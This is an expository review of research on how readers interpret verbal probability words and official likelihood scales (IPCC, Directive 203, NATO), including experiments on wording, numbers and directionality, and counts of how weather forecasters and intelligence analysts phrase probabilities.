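Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used a quicker method with 809 members of the public. They asked for a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for each of the seven terms in Directive 203. They scored the best estimate 1 and the two limits 0, then joined the three points with straight lines to make a triangle.

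Suppose Anna says that "likely" means 55 to 90 percent, and ideally 70. Ben says it means 60 to 100 percent, and ideally 85. Their scores are as follows.

| Probability | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's score for "likely" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ben's score for "likely" | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Anna's score of 0.5 at 80 percent means that she considers "likely" a passable but not good description of an 80 percent chance. The score is not itself a probability. The average never reaches 1 because no probability is ideal for both of them.

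*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that most of the functions researchers had measured were broad, meaning that one person would apply a phrase to a wide range of probabilities. When people gave only a lower and an upper limit for a phrase, the typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". So "possible" is vague even to a single reader, and readers also differ in what they take it to mean.

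The functions also differ in shape. In one of Budescu and Wallsten's experiments, two thirds of the functions for "unlikely" had a single peak at some moderately low probability, so the word fitted a tiny probability less well. Another quarter kept rising as the probability fell to zero. These two shapes correspond roughly to two kinds of official scale. People in the larger group use "unlikely" as a band, as Directive 203 does, while those in the smaller group consider a 1 percent chance a perfectly good example of "unlikely", as the IPCC does.

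Wallsten and colleagues described the differences between individuals as "large but stable". A person tends to interpret a word the same way on different occasions, but is less consistent when choosing which words to use. In a 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten, 20 participants used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities shown on spinners. In about half of the cases, the use of a phrase varied more from trial to trial for one person than it did between people. Still, a minister who sees the same briefing officer every morning has a fair chance of learning what he means by "likely", an opportunity that the many readers of a published report don't have.

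### How the event changes the word

These findings all concern words shown alone or beside a spinner. In a report, a verbal probability always refers to some event, and readers bring their own knowledge of that event.

The clearest evidence concerns base rates, meaning how common an event is in general. In a separate 1986 study that Wallsten and Budescu review, weather forecasters interpreted "chance", which the National Weather Service defines as 30 to 50 percent in rain forecasts. On average, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained, which is common, to mean 39 percent, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu jab, which are rare, to mean 18 percent. The forecasters used the official definition at work but did not carry it over to medicine. Wallsten and Budescu concluded that "meanings cannot be legislated". That is rather strong for one experiment outside the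 forecasters' field, since they might still have kept to the definition for rain.

Adjusting a word in this way can be reasonable. If a stranger who knows little about vaccines writes that there is "a chance" of a dangerous reaction, a reader should also take into account that such reactions are rare. An expert, however, will normally have allowed for the base rate before choosing the word, so a reader who lowers the probability again is counting the base rate twice.

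The evidence on severity is less clear. In a 1990 study that Wallsten and Budescu discuss, Weber and Hilton found that people gave phrases higher numbers when the medical outcome was worse. Serious illnesses also tend to be rarer than mild ones, which should push the numbers down, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Sutherland and colleagues found no such difference when they asked cancer patients about side effects of a blood transfusion, one of which was death. Whether an outcome is welcome may matter too. In a French study by Mullet and Rivet, the same phrases got higher numbers on average for a child's chance of passing a test than for the chance of failing it.

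Heuer called verbal probabilities "empty shells" and worried most that readers fill them with what they already believe. His example is a report that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the US embassy in Cairo. Neither an ambassador who already thinks the chance is one in a hundred nor one who thinks it is one in four will find a reason in the report to change his mind, though the second has good reason to do much more about the threat. The example is hypothetical, but the effect it describes would explain why, as Heuer mentions, many officials complain that they learn little from intelligence reports.

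In two studies that Wallsten and Budescu review, people who received a verbal forecast generally took it to mean a probability closer to 50 percent than the sender intended. A forecaster who writes "almost certain" for a 95 percent chance is therefore likely to leave many readers less sure than she is.

### A 30 percent chance of what?

Numbers would remove much of this variation, but readers also have to know which event each number describes. Weather services learned this early because they have published probabilities of rain for decades.

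Some meteorologists had argued for leaving probabilities out of public forecasts because people misunderstood them. *Misinterpretations of precipitation probability forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) pointed out that earlier studies could not distinguish between people who misunderstood what "30 percent" means and people who misunderstood which event had a 30 percent chance of happening. Murphy and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, many of them students. The respondents often misunderstood the event, and did so about as often when the forecast contained no probability, so removing the numbers would not have prevented the confusion.

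Only about half the population knows what a 20 percent chance of rain means, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), a report on research by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues. In some other surveys, as many as 80 percent of respondents got it wrong. According to Joslyn, the forecast means that it will rain on 20 percent of days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions. Many people instead take the 20 percent to be the share of the area that will get wet, or the share of the time during which rain will fall.

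Both mistakes lead people to treat possible rain as certain. A family planning a picnic may conclude that they are sure to get a short shower, when the forecaster meant that they had an 80 percent chance of staying dry. They understand that "20 percent" is a proportion, but they apply it to hours or square miles instead of to the chance of any rain where they are. The forecasters are partly responsible, because "20 percent chance of rain" does not specify the place or the period.

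Forecasts in words can also leave unclear what the probability refers to. A "probable human carcinogen" is a substance that probably can cause cancer in people. As Spedden and Ryan explain, the label does not give the chance that somebody exposed to it will fall ill, though a worried reader could easily think it does. Heuer rightly objected to the phrase "at this time" in warnings of attacks because it does not specify a period. If the risk is 5 percent each month, it is much larger over a year. Heuer added up twelve months to get 60 percent, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

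### What naming a number leaves out

Most of these surveys ask people to translate a word into a percentage, which they rarely do in ordinary life. Surveys of isolated words may also understate the disagreement. Wallsten and Budescu report two studies, one of political forecasters and one of students, in which answers for most phrases varied more in a specific context than without one. Wark repeated some of his expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names of people and countries changed, and the most common answers stayed within 10 points. But the most common answer can stay the same even when the other answers vary more, and Wark himself called the results inconclusive.

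The psychologist Teigen has argued since the 1980s that it is too narrow to treat verbal probabilities as imperfect substitutes for numbers, because they also carry other implications in conversation. For example, "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that something won't happen, while "realistic possibility" draws attention to the chance that it will. Surveys that record only a percentage don't capture these implications.

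Disagreement in a survey also does not necessarily lead to bad decisions. Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten had people bid for lotteries whose probabilities they saw as numbers, as spinners or in words they had supplied themselves. People won only 1.2 percent more and lost 4.7 percent less with numbers than with words. Budescu and Wallsten later had one person describe the spinner and another place the bid. The average bids and expected gains were the same whether the description used words or numbers. Like the averages for single words, these averages obscure variation, because individual decisions varied somewhat more when the probabilities were given in words.

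Stating probabilities in words can also change which option people prefer. González-Vallejo and colleagues asked people to rank gambles in which the larger prizes were harder to win. The rankings tended to follow the probabilities when these were given as numbers, but tended to follow the prizes when the probabilities were given in words. Wallsten and Budescu explain this by proposing that people give more weight to whichever piece of information is more precise. If that is right, a reader could take "likely" to mean exactly the 70 percent the writer intended and still give the word less weight than the number.

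## Experiments on scales, numbers and wording

Surveys show how people interpret probability words when they aren't given definitions. The IPCC and the intelligence agencies publish definitions, and several research groups have tested whether these help. In most of the experiments, participants read a sentence from a report and estimate the probability its author had in mind, often with the lowest and highest values the author could have meant. Some participants get more help interpreting the word than others, and the experimenters compare all the answers with the official range.

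### A table to consult or a range in the sentence

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's scale on 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60 percent of them students. Each person read 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report. One group got no guidance. A second saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each probability term in the text, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

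The table helped only slightly. Across the four main terms, people who could consult it gave a range entirely within the official one 14 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people without guidance. Printing a range in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 percent.

Most of the errors were toward 50 percent. When the text gave no range, the median best estimate was 33 percent for both "unlikely", which the IPCC defined as below 33 percent, and "very unlikely", which it defined as below 10 percent. When the text gave ranges, the medians were 24 and 17 percent. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent, and Budescu and colleagues found it hard to believe that the IPCC had meant anything that low. If they are right, readers think climate scientists are less sure of their main findings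 than the scientists actually are.

The experiment had some flaws. The first 79 people went only to the two groups without ranges in the text, so the assignment was not fully random. To get enough sentences with negative terms, Budescu and colleagues also reversed some sentences with positive terms, producing statements such as "it is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who loses track of the two negatives will give a high number where a low one is correct. But answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term, so this confusion probably explains only part of the result.

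Budescu and others repeated the test with a representative US sample (2012) and then with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages (2014). Wintle and colleagues give the main figures. In the US study, best estimates fell inside the official range for 21 percent of items with no guidance, 19 percent with the table and 30 percent with the range in the text. In the international study, 27 percent of answers were consistent with the scale when people had a link to the table, and 40 percent when they had the range in the text. People opened the link only about one time in eight.

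In the international study, answers also leaned towards 50 percent, and printed ranges made interpretations more similar across languages. In the US study, interpretations varied with people's political ideology and views on climate change, but the printed ranges helped regardless of those views.

So most people in both later studies gave answers that did not fit the range, even with it in front of them. Wintle and colleagues suspect that the IPCC's nested ranges confuse readers, who may not realise that "likely" extends to 100 percent. That can't be the whole explanation, because someone who thinks "likely" means 67 to 90 percent will still give a best estimate inside the official range. The notation may matter more. In an experiment by Harris and others, cited by Wintle and colleagues, answers were less drawn to the middle when people saw "66–100%" than when they saw "> 66%".

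### The same test with the American intelligence scale

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Directive 203, whose ranges do not overlap. Their 924 participants had signed up to hear about a larger research project, and just over half were Australian. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw the probability words without ranges, and another could click a link to the table of ranges. A third could hover over the word to see its range in a pop-up box, and the fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

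The main measure was how much a reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent, while Directive 203 defines it as 5 to 20 percent. The two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together span 19 points (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent.

The average overlap was 32 percent with words alone, 39 percent with the link, 40 percent with the pop-up and 66 percent with brackets. Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it, and those who did looked at the table for about two of the eight sentences. Their average overlap was 44 percent, and it was 49 percent for people who said they had used the pop-up. Both groups had chosen to look, so they were probably more careful than average, but they still did worse than people who were shown the range in brackets without having to do anything.

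Mandel and Irwin objected to this measure and re-analysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021). Under the original formula, a reader who says that an even chance means 45 to 55 percent, when the official range is 40 to 60, scores only 50 percent, although the reader's whole range lies within the official one. Mandel and Irwin instead calculated how much of the reader's range falls inside the official one, which gives this reader 100 percent. Agreement rose in every format, but the brackets kept their advantage.

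### Whether the word adds anything to the number

If readers need the number, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this in an experiment with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. They used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. Participants first saw the scale and then read about a crisis that had displaced 1,000 civilians. An analyst forecast that half the civilians would survive or, in another version, that half would die. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a word with its range, or a range alone.

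The word with its range and the range alone worked equally well, and both did much better than the word alone. The table compares the share of answers that fitted the official range in this experiment and the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Scale | Word only | Word, with the scale available | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sample, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
| 24 countries, 2014 | IPCC | – | 27% | 40% | – |
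| Mostly Australian sample, 2019 | Directive 203 | 59% | 64–65% | 82% | – |
| US and Canadian sample, 2021 | NATO | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Results are harder to compare between rows than within a row, because the samples differed and a wide official range is easier to hit than a narrow one. The IPCC's "very likely" covers 10 percentage points, while NATO's "likely" covers 30. Still, Wintle's participants did better with no guidance than the international sample did with the IPCC's ranges in the text, so a scale close to ordinary usage may help as much as a better format.

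Mandel and Irwin also removed the numbers from the scale for half of the people in the word-only group, leaving just a ranked list of terms. This half's best estimates did not differ significantly from those of the other half, who had seen the official definition of "likely" moments earlier. This is stronger evidence against relying on a separate table than the low click rates, because the other half certainly had the table in front of them.

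In the word-only group, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50 percent. Nearly a quarter of the group answered exactly 50, compared with 3 percent of those who saw only the range. Some of them may have meant that they didn't know. About one in ten gave 50 percent as the best estimate with almost no margin on either side, which Mandel and Irwin take as a sign that some people cannot translate a verbal probability into a number. But the sentence they read said that *half* of the civilians would survive, and a hurried reader could easily have answered with that half. The disadvantage of words may therefore be smaller than this experiment suggests.

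In all of these experiments, a participant who sees a range such as "60% – 90%" and is asked what the analyst meant can get full marks by copying the numbers. The results therefore show that people notice the range and use it to answer the question, but not that they understand it or would act on it.

The evidence is divided on whether adding a word to a number does any harm. Mandel and Irwin found neither harm nor benefit. In a 2016 medical experiment by Knapp and colleagues, people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment when they read that side effects affected "up to 1 in 10" patients, and overestimated them far more when the word "common" came with the figure. In *Communicating uncertain climate futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier reviews and concluded that numbers work better than words but that a combination may be best. The effect may depend on whether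 the word fits the number, since "common" sounds like more than one patient in ten, while "likely" roughly agrees with "60 to 90 percent".

The combined format is also ambiguous. In "likely (55–80%)", the brackets define the word, but a reader could reasonably take them as the analyst's own estimate of the uncertainty and conclude that the analyst has ruled out 50 percent. Mandel and Irwin would drop the words, so that a range could only be the analyst's estimate. Budescu and colleagues would keep the word and adjust the range to the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". Their experiment suggests that readers would notice the difference. People who saw the narrower ranges typically gave a range 11 points wide for "very likely", compared with 23 points for people who saw the official ranges.

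### Fitting the scale to its readers

An agency could choose numbers that match what readers already take each phrase to mean, instead of teaching them the official numbers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). In the simpler of their two methods, they counted how many people gave each number as their best estimate for each phrase. They set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the number that equally many people assigned to each. The other method used membership functions. People understood the resulting scales better than those of the IPCC and of the American and British intelligence agencies.

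A scale made from people's answers will naturally fit similar answers, which partly explains this result. But Ho and colleagues derived their intelligence scale from Canadian analysts and then checked it on British ones, which makes the finding more convincing, although both groups were small.

Wintle and colleagues applied the same methods to their survey of the public and found that Directive 203 already fits ordinary usage fairly well. The fit was almost perfect for "roughly even chance" and poorer for "unlikely" and "likely", which people placed further from 50 percent than the midpoints of the official ranges. People took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than the official range and "almost certainly" to mean a lower one. A scale built from such answers may have no word for a 1 percent risk, so an agency that warns of rare disasters would still need to give a number.

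### Directionality

The experiments described so far treat a word as a more or less clear way of conveying a number. Teigen has long argued that a phrase also points the reader towards the event happening or not happening, which is called its directionality. "There is a small chance of flooding" has positive directionality, while "flooding is unlikely" has negative directionality.

Psychologists identify the direction of a phrase by asking people to complete a sentence. People usually complete "There is a chance of a flood, because…" with a reason to expect one, such as heavy rain, and "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…" with a reason not to expect one.

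Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). In the second experiment, 481 UK residents saw forecasts with either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability people took it to mean | 24% | 19% |
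| Chose a reason against the event | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

People gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", yet they took "unlikely" as a sign of disagreement more than twice as often. This makes sense because people often use "unlikely" to contradict somebody in conversation. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people tended to describe a 30 percent chance as "unlikely" when the previous speaker had said 50 percent, and as "a chance" when the speaker had said 10 percent.

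In the experiment in the last row of the table, participants saw a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, and had to choose an amount that was "unlikely". Most chose one that no model had predicted, although as a group they had said the word meant a probability of about 24 percent. The 86 percent who answered every question about the graph correctly chose extreme values just as often as the rest, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the result. A scientist who calls a one-metre rise "unlikely" may therefore leave readers thinking that no evidence supports it.

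The third experiment presented the forecasts as newspaper headlines. For a rise in temperature, "unlikely" had a very large effect, lowering the number of scientists readers expected to agree by 1.17 standard deviations. For a decrease in rainfall in Africa, the difference was only 0.21 standard deviations.

In the fifth experiment, Juanchich and colleagues added a numerical range. They told 802 people what the IPCC said about global warming reaching 3°C, in one of four versions, and asked how many scientists out of 100 would agree. The average answers were 40 for "likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C", 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The range thus worked like a positive phrase and avoided suggesting disagreement. But it wasn't neutral in direction, since 79% of the people who saw it said that it made them think of warming reaching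 3°C, compared with 34% for "unlikely".

Juanchich and colleagues had also expected the positive phrases to cause more concern, but they did not. Average concern was between 2.6 and 2.8 on a four-point scale in all four groups, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. One participant said the negative wording could itself be alarming because it sounded like a denial that the problem was serious. In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" did cause more concern than "unlikely", for both temperature and winter rainfall. Juanchich and colleagues write in their discussion that "unlikely" consistently reduced concern, which is too strong given the fifth experiment's result.

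The effect on perceived agreement also varied. In the sixth experiment, it appeared for temperature forecasts that assumed low emissions, but was small or absent when the forecast exceeded what people already expected. All of these participants lived in the UK, and few were likely to have worked with such probabilities. It is unclear whether ministers or intelligence analysts respond the same way.

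Juanchich and colleagues recommend using positive phrases for improbable but well-supported outcomes and reserving "unlikely" for claims that deserve dismissal, such as the idea that the current climate change is natural. This is sensible, but it gives the writer some power over what the reader attends to. Directive 203 and the British Yardstick already choose between positive and negative phrases for analysts, and they choose differently for a 40 percent chance.

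### Likelihood and confidence together

Readers of intelligence and climate reports often have to combine a likelihood with a rating of analytic confidence. In principle, the likelihood should set the middle of their estimated range, and the confidence rating should affect only its width. If a reader takes "likely" to mean about 70 percent, high confidence might give her a range of 65 to 75 percent, and low confidence might widen it to 50 to 90 percent.

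Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that confidence ratings changed where people placed their estimates more than how wide they made them. They ran two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, and the first included 41 intelligence analysts. Analysts and laypeople both treated confidence partly as a second statement of likelihood, a confusion ODNI hoped to avoid by putting confidence and likelihood in separate sentences.

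People who write such reports also often interpret the terms differently from the official definitions. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked scientists working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports what range of probabilities best represented terms such as "likely" with high confidence and "likely" with medium confidence. The scientists gave ranges that were about 3 percentage points wider on average for medium confidence, but both ends also moved towards 50 percent. Half of the ranges for "likely" with high confidence lay inside the official one, compared with only 18 percent for "likely" with medium confidence.

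The scoring method exaggerates that drop. Kause and colleagues counted a range as accurate only if all of it fell inside the official range, so a scientist who sensibly widened her range because the evidence was weaker was more likely to be marked wrong. Even so, the 50 percent figure for high confidence is low for people whose job includes using the scale. Physical scientists reported following the guidance more often than engineers and social scientists did. Some authors doubted that it suited their field at all, including one who asked how likely it was that "mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things".

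*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes several meanings of "confidence". In its experiments, whose participants included 223 national security officials, each kind of confidence had its own effect on how officials evaluated high-stakes decisions. So officials can respond to differences in confidence when a report explains them. Readers who see only a rating of "moderate" have to guess which kind of confidence the analyst means.

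### From interpretation to decisions

A reader can give the right number for a probability word and still make a poor decision. Duke tested both interpretation and decision-making in *Probability and confidence* (2023). Participants read about three overseas military operations, each with an analyst's judgement that stated a likelihood and a level of confidence. They gave a numerical estimate and then said whether they would support approving or delaying the operation.

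Duke compared four formats in two experiments with 275 and 796 people. One group saw only the words, a second also got a standard table, a third got a table with ranges that varied with the level of confidence, and a fourth saw such a range in the text. Adding a table or printing the range improved people's interpretation of the likelihood. Duke expected the varying ranges to help people understand confidence, but no format improved their interpretation of it. Participants did not adjust the width of the ranges they gave, or their support for the operations, to the confidence level as they should have.

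Explaining why the analyst was uncertain worked better. In a third experiment, with 510 people, those who were told the source of the uncertainty matched their approval of the operation more closely to the confidence level. Duke had also tried such an explanation in the second experiment but reports the improvement only for the third, so the finding needs repeating. It still favours the British practice of adding a short statement on the source of uncertainty.

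Direction can also change decisions. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game from 2020 in which players decided whether to leave an area at risk of a landslide. Players were less likely to leave when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". In a medical experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

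These experiments show that wording affects choices, but not which choice is better, because that depends on costs. If protecting a crop from frost costs a fruit grower $1,000, and frost would destroy $10,000 worth of unprotected fruit, protection pays whenever the chance of frost is above 1,000/10,000, or 10 percent. She should therefore protect the crop if the forecast is 20 percent. If the forecast is "frost is unlikely" and she uses the IPCC's scale, she can't tell whether to protect it, because "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33 percent. The phrase may even persuade her to do nothing, because it directs her attention to a night without frost.

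Weather researchers have done the most work on how to present probabilities. In *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a "living" systematic review, Ripberger and colleagues examined how risk messages with probabilities affect people's decisions to protect themselves. They concluded that average people can understand and use probability information if forecasters present it well, and that it then generally improves decisions. The confusion about what a "20 percent chance of rain" refers to shows why presentation matters.

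The review supports giving people probabilities, but it does not show whether words or numbers are better. In the lottery experiments by Budescu and Wallsten, people who received probabilities in words earned nearly as much as those who received numbers. This result may not apply to a household deciding once whether to evacuate, because a lottery player bids many times and the errors partly cancel.

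### Trust, and blame after a miss

The old complaint about "bogus precision" is partly a worry that readers will trust numbers too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) call this worry a fear of "illusions of rigor". They quote a US Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum that told analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood.

This fear has some basis. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people regarded numerical probabilities as more scientific and trustworthy, and their own participants expected slightly more scientists to agree with a numerical range than with any of the verbal forecasts. They had little reason to expect this, since the format of a forecast doesn't reveal how many scientists support it. If numbers increase trust regardless of the strength of the evidence, they help well-founded forecasts but also make poor ones more dangerous. A range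 that matches the evidence should reduce this risk if readers notice its width, as Budescu and colleagues' participants did.

According to Juanchich and colleagues, some studies found that admitting uncertainty makes a speaker seem less competent, while others found that it increases trust in scientists. Greater trust does not always lead to greater compliance. In a study of Covid-19 vaccines by Petersen and colleagues, openness about a vaccine's negative features made people more trusting but less willing to accept the vaccine.

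The direction of a phrase affects how good a forecast looks after the event. Wintle and colleagues describe research in which people compared "it is entirely possible that I will succeed" with "it is not quite certain that I will succeed". The two phrases express similar probabilities, but when success followed, the first seemed more correct and made the outcome seem less surprising.

The same probably applies to warnings. Suppose two forecasters each see a 20 percent chance of a flood, and one writes "there is a small possibility" while the other writes "unlikely". If the flood comes, the first will seem to have warned people and the second will seem to have been wrong, even though both made the same forecast. A forecaster who fears blame for a missed disaster therefore has a reason to choose positive phrases whatever the evidence. This would be a subtler form of the self-protection that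 Kent suspected in his colleagues. Stating "20 percent" makes it harder, though the public may still blame the forecaster after a flood.

### Readers who find numbers difficult

A common argument for using words is that many people are bad at mathematics. Friedman and colleagues report the concern that, for people who find numbers counterintuitive, quantifying judgements would be like "speaking in a second language" and cause avoidable errors.

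Numerate people understand official probabilities better. Among Wintle's participants who had access to the official ranges, the correlation between numeracy and overlap with the scale was 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Mandel and Irwin found correlations of about 0.2. But they also found slightly weaker correlations with verbal reasoning, and the people who answered "50 percent" to a verbal forecast were no less numerate than the others. Words on an official scale are not an easy alternative for someone who struggles with numbers, because understanding them correctly means converting them into numbers.

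These correlations don't show whether less numerate readers do better with words than with numbers, which is what the argument requires. Medical research comes closer to answering this. One review summarised by Craig and colleagues covered 52 studies and found that patients differ in how well they understand percentages. Another, covering 84 studies, found that people judged risks less accurately, and thought them higher, when they read words than when they read frequencies such as "3 in 100" or saw icon arrays (grids of, for example, 100 small figures with 3 coloured in). Craig and colleagues concluded that icon arrays and bar charts improve understanding. Most of this research concerned health in North America and Europe. Doctors can often supply a frequency from past patients, but an analyst estimating the chance of a coup has no such group to count.

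Simple symbols can confuse readers. For its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019), the European Food Safety Authority tested ways of describing uncertainty, including a table that used plus and minus signs to show the direction in which each source of uncertainty might shift the result. A focus group of non-specialists found the table confusing and thought that the pluses and minuses cancelled each other out.

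Studies since the late 1980s, including those by Brun and Teigen and by Erev and Cohen, have found that people on average prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Words come more easily to the speaker, but the listener has to work out what they mean. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, most laypeople preferred the numerical format, while intelligence analysts were about equally divided. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

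This weakens the argument that agencies use words for the reader's sake. It doesn't prove that numbers serve readers better because, as Craig and colleagues point out, people don't always understand their preferred format best. Irwin and Mandel found a more direct reason to doubt that words are easier. They asked people for a best estimate of "likely" and "unlikely" and, after a few other tasks, for the lowest and highest values. More than half of the laypeople and about a quarter of the analysts gave contradictory answers.

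## Records of how weather and intelligence services use the words

The experiments mostly favour giving readers a number, alone or next to the word. Several researchers have counted the expressions of probability that forecasters and analysts use in their messages and reports.

Lenhardt, Cross and colleagues (2020), in *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?*, coded 8,900 tweets from local offices of the US National Weather Service. A conference poster on the same study gives the number of offices as 89 and explains the method. The coders first checked whether a tweet contained a forecast, then whether the forecaster expressed a probability or presented the event as guaranteed. They noted whether each probability was in words or numbers, and sorted the words into qualified expressions, which give some idea of how large the probability is, and unqualified ones, which don't. For example,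 one forecaster tweeted that severe thunderstorms were "possible" on a Friday, that damaging winds were also "possible", and that the risk was "low". The coders recorded each "possible" as unqualified and "low risk" as qualified.

*Communicating Probability Information in Hurricane Forecasts* (Rosen, Krocak and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much of the same team, summarises the results. Fewer than 1 percent of the messages that expressed a probability contained a number. In 95 percent, the forecaster used words that didn't indicate how large the probability was, and in 40 percent simply called storms or tornadoes "possible", a word that means different things to different readers.

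Most researchers recommend giving a word with a number, but according to the poster only 0.08 percent of the tweets did so, or about seven out of 8,900. That figure may not be final, because the poster also reports 48 unqualified words for every qualified one, a higher ratio than the article's percentages suggest. The poster lists 79 different unqualified expressions and 61 qualified ones, so the forecasters were not using a short common list like the one for rain.

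### Hurricane forecasters had the numbers

Tornado forecasters have a reasonable excuse for using words: they often lack a good number to give, because they get relatively little guidance on how probable a severe storm is at a particular time and place. Hurricane forecasters get much more guidance, and in the early 1980s meteorologists were already working on the probability of a storm striking a given place. If missing numbers were the main reason for using words, tweets about hurricanes should contain more percentages.

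Rosen and colleagues tested this with tweets about Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017 and Florence in 2018. They found 2,138 forecasts that expressed a probability, and the pattern was almost the same as for tornadoes.

| Source of the tweets | Forecasts | Words alone | Words and numbers | Numbers alone | Worded forecasts with a qualifier such as "high" or "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
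| National Hurricane Center | 94 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Local Weather Service offices | 424 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Television meteorologists | 1,620 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% |

The most common word did change. Almost half of the forecasts with only unqualified words contained a form of "expect". The next most common words were "could", "likely" and "possible".

The coding makes the forecasters look somewhat vaguer than they were. Rosen and colleagues give several examples of words without a qualifier, and one is a tweet saying that a further 10 to 25 inches of rain are "expected" over five days. That range describes the amount of rain, not its probability, but many readers would find it more useful than a percentage. The researchers also collected the text of the tweets, so a probability printed on an attached map would presumably not have counted.

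Rosen and colleagues argue that a lack of numbers does not explain why forecasters use words, and their data support this, at least for hurricanes. They point out that most hurricane probabilities apply to a single point and are hard to summarise for a whole region, and they suspect that forecasters lack training in when to use numbers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither tweet study asked the forecasters why they wrote as they did.

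Forecasters adjust their wording to the situation. In *A rhetorical storm*, a master's thesis on tornado tweets, Rosen found fewer expressions of uncertainty as a tornado came closer in time, and fewer in tweets from areas that had more tornadoes.

In a survey by Rosen and colleagues, about three quarters of US adults wanted both words and numbers from forecasters, and about 14 percent wanted only words, so public demand doesn't explain the shortage of numbers. Respondents also rated sample hurricane forecasts 0.16 to 0.40 points more reliable on a five-point scale when the forecasts included a number. Part of that difference may come from the wording. One version of the wind forecast gave only "a chance" of hurricane-force winds, while the other gave a 50 percent chance, which is higher than many people would have guessed.

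### What intelligence analysts wrote

In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (2008), Rachel Kesselman did a similar count for US intelligence, searching for 50 expressions in the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. Kristan Wheaton gives more of Kesselman's results in *Saying One Thing And Doing Another* (2008), a post on the intelligence analysis blog Sources and Methods. She used 120 estimates, 20 from each decade. The most common expression by far was "will", as in "X will happen", which appeared 717 times, or about six times per estimate. Its use did not change significantly from decade to decade.

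Wheaton found this hard to reconcile with what intelligence officials say about their work. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, had recently recalled telling a group of investment bankers that "we cannot claim certainty for our judgments". In some of the 717 cases, the analyst may not have been claiming certainty, because Wheaton doesn't explain how Kesselman counted phrases such as "will probably", which express uncertainty.

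Kesselman also searched the estimates for the nine terms that the National Intelligence Council, which produces them, had approved by the time of her study. Analysts had relied almost entirely on "probably" and "likely" and rarely or never used the other seven. The list was only a few years old, so most of these analysts were not breaking any rule. But their habits suggest that a scale with seven or nine steps requires finer distinctions than analysts usually made in writing.

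Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012) examined 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16, or 4 percent, expressed any probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even". Another 70 described several possible outcomes without indicating, even in words, how probable each one was. More than half of the estimates covered just one possibility. One exception, a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, described four scenarios for the next year and gave each a rough probability.

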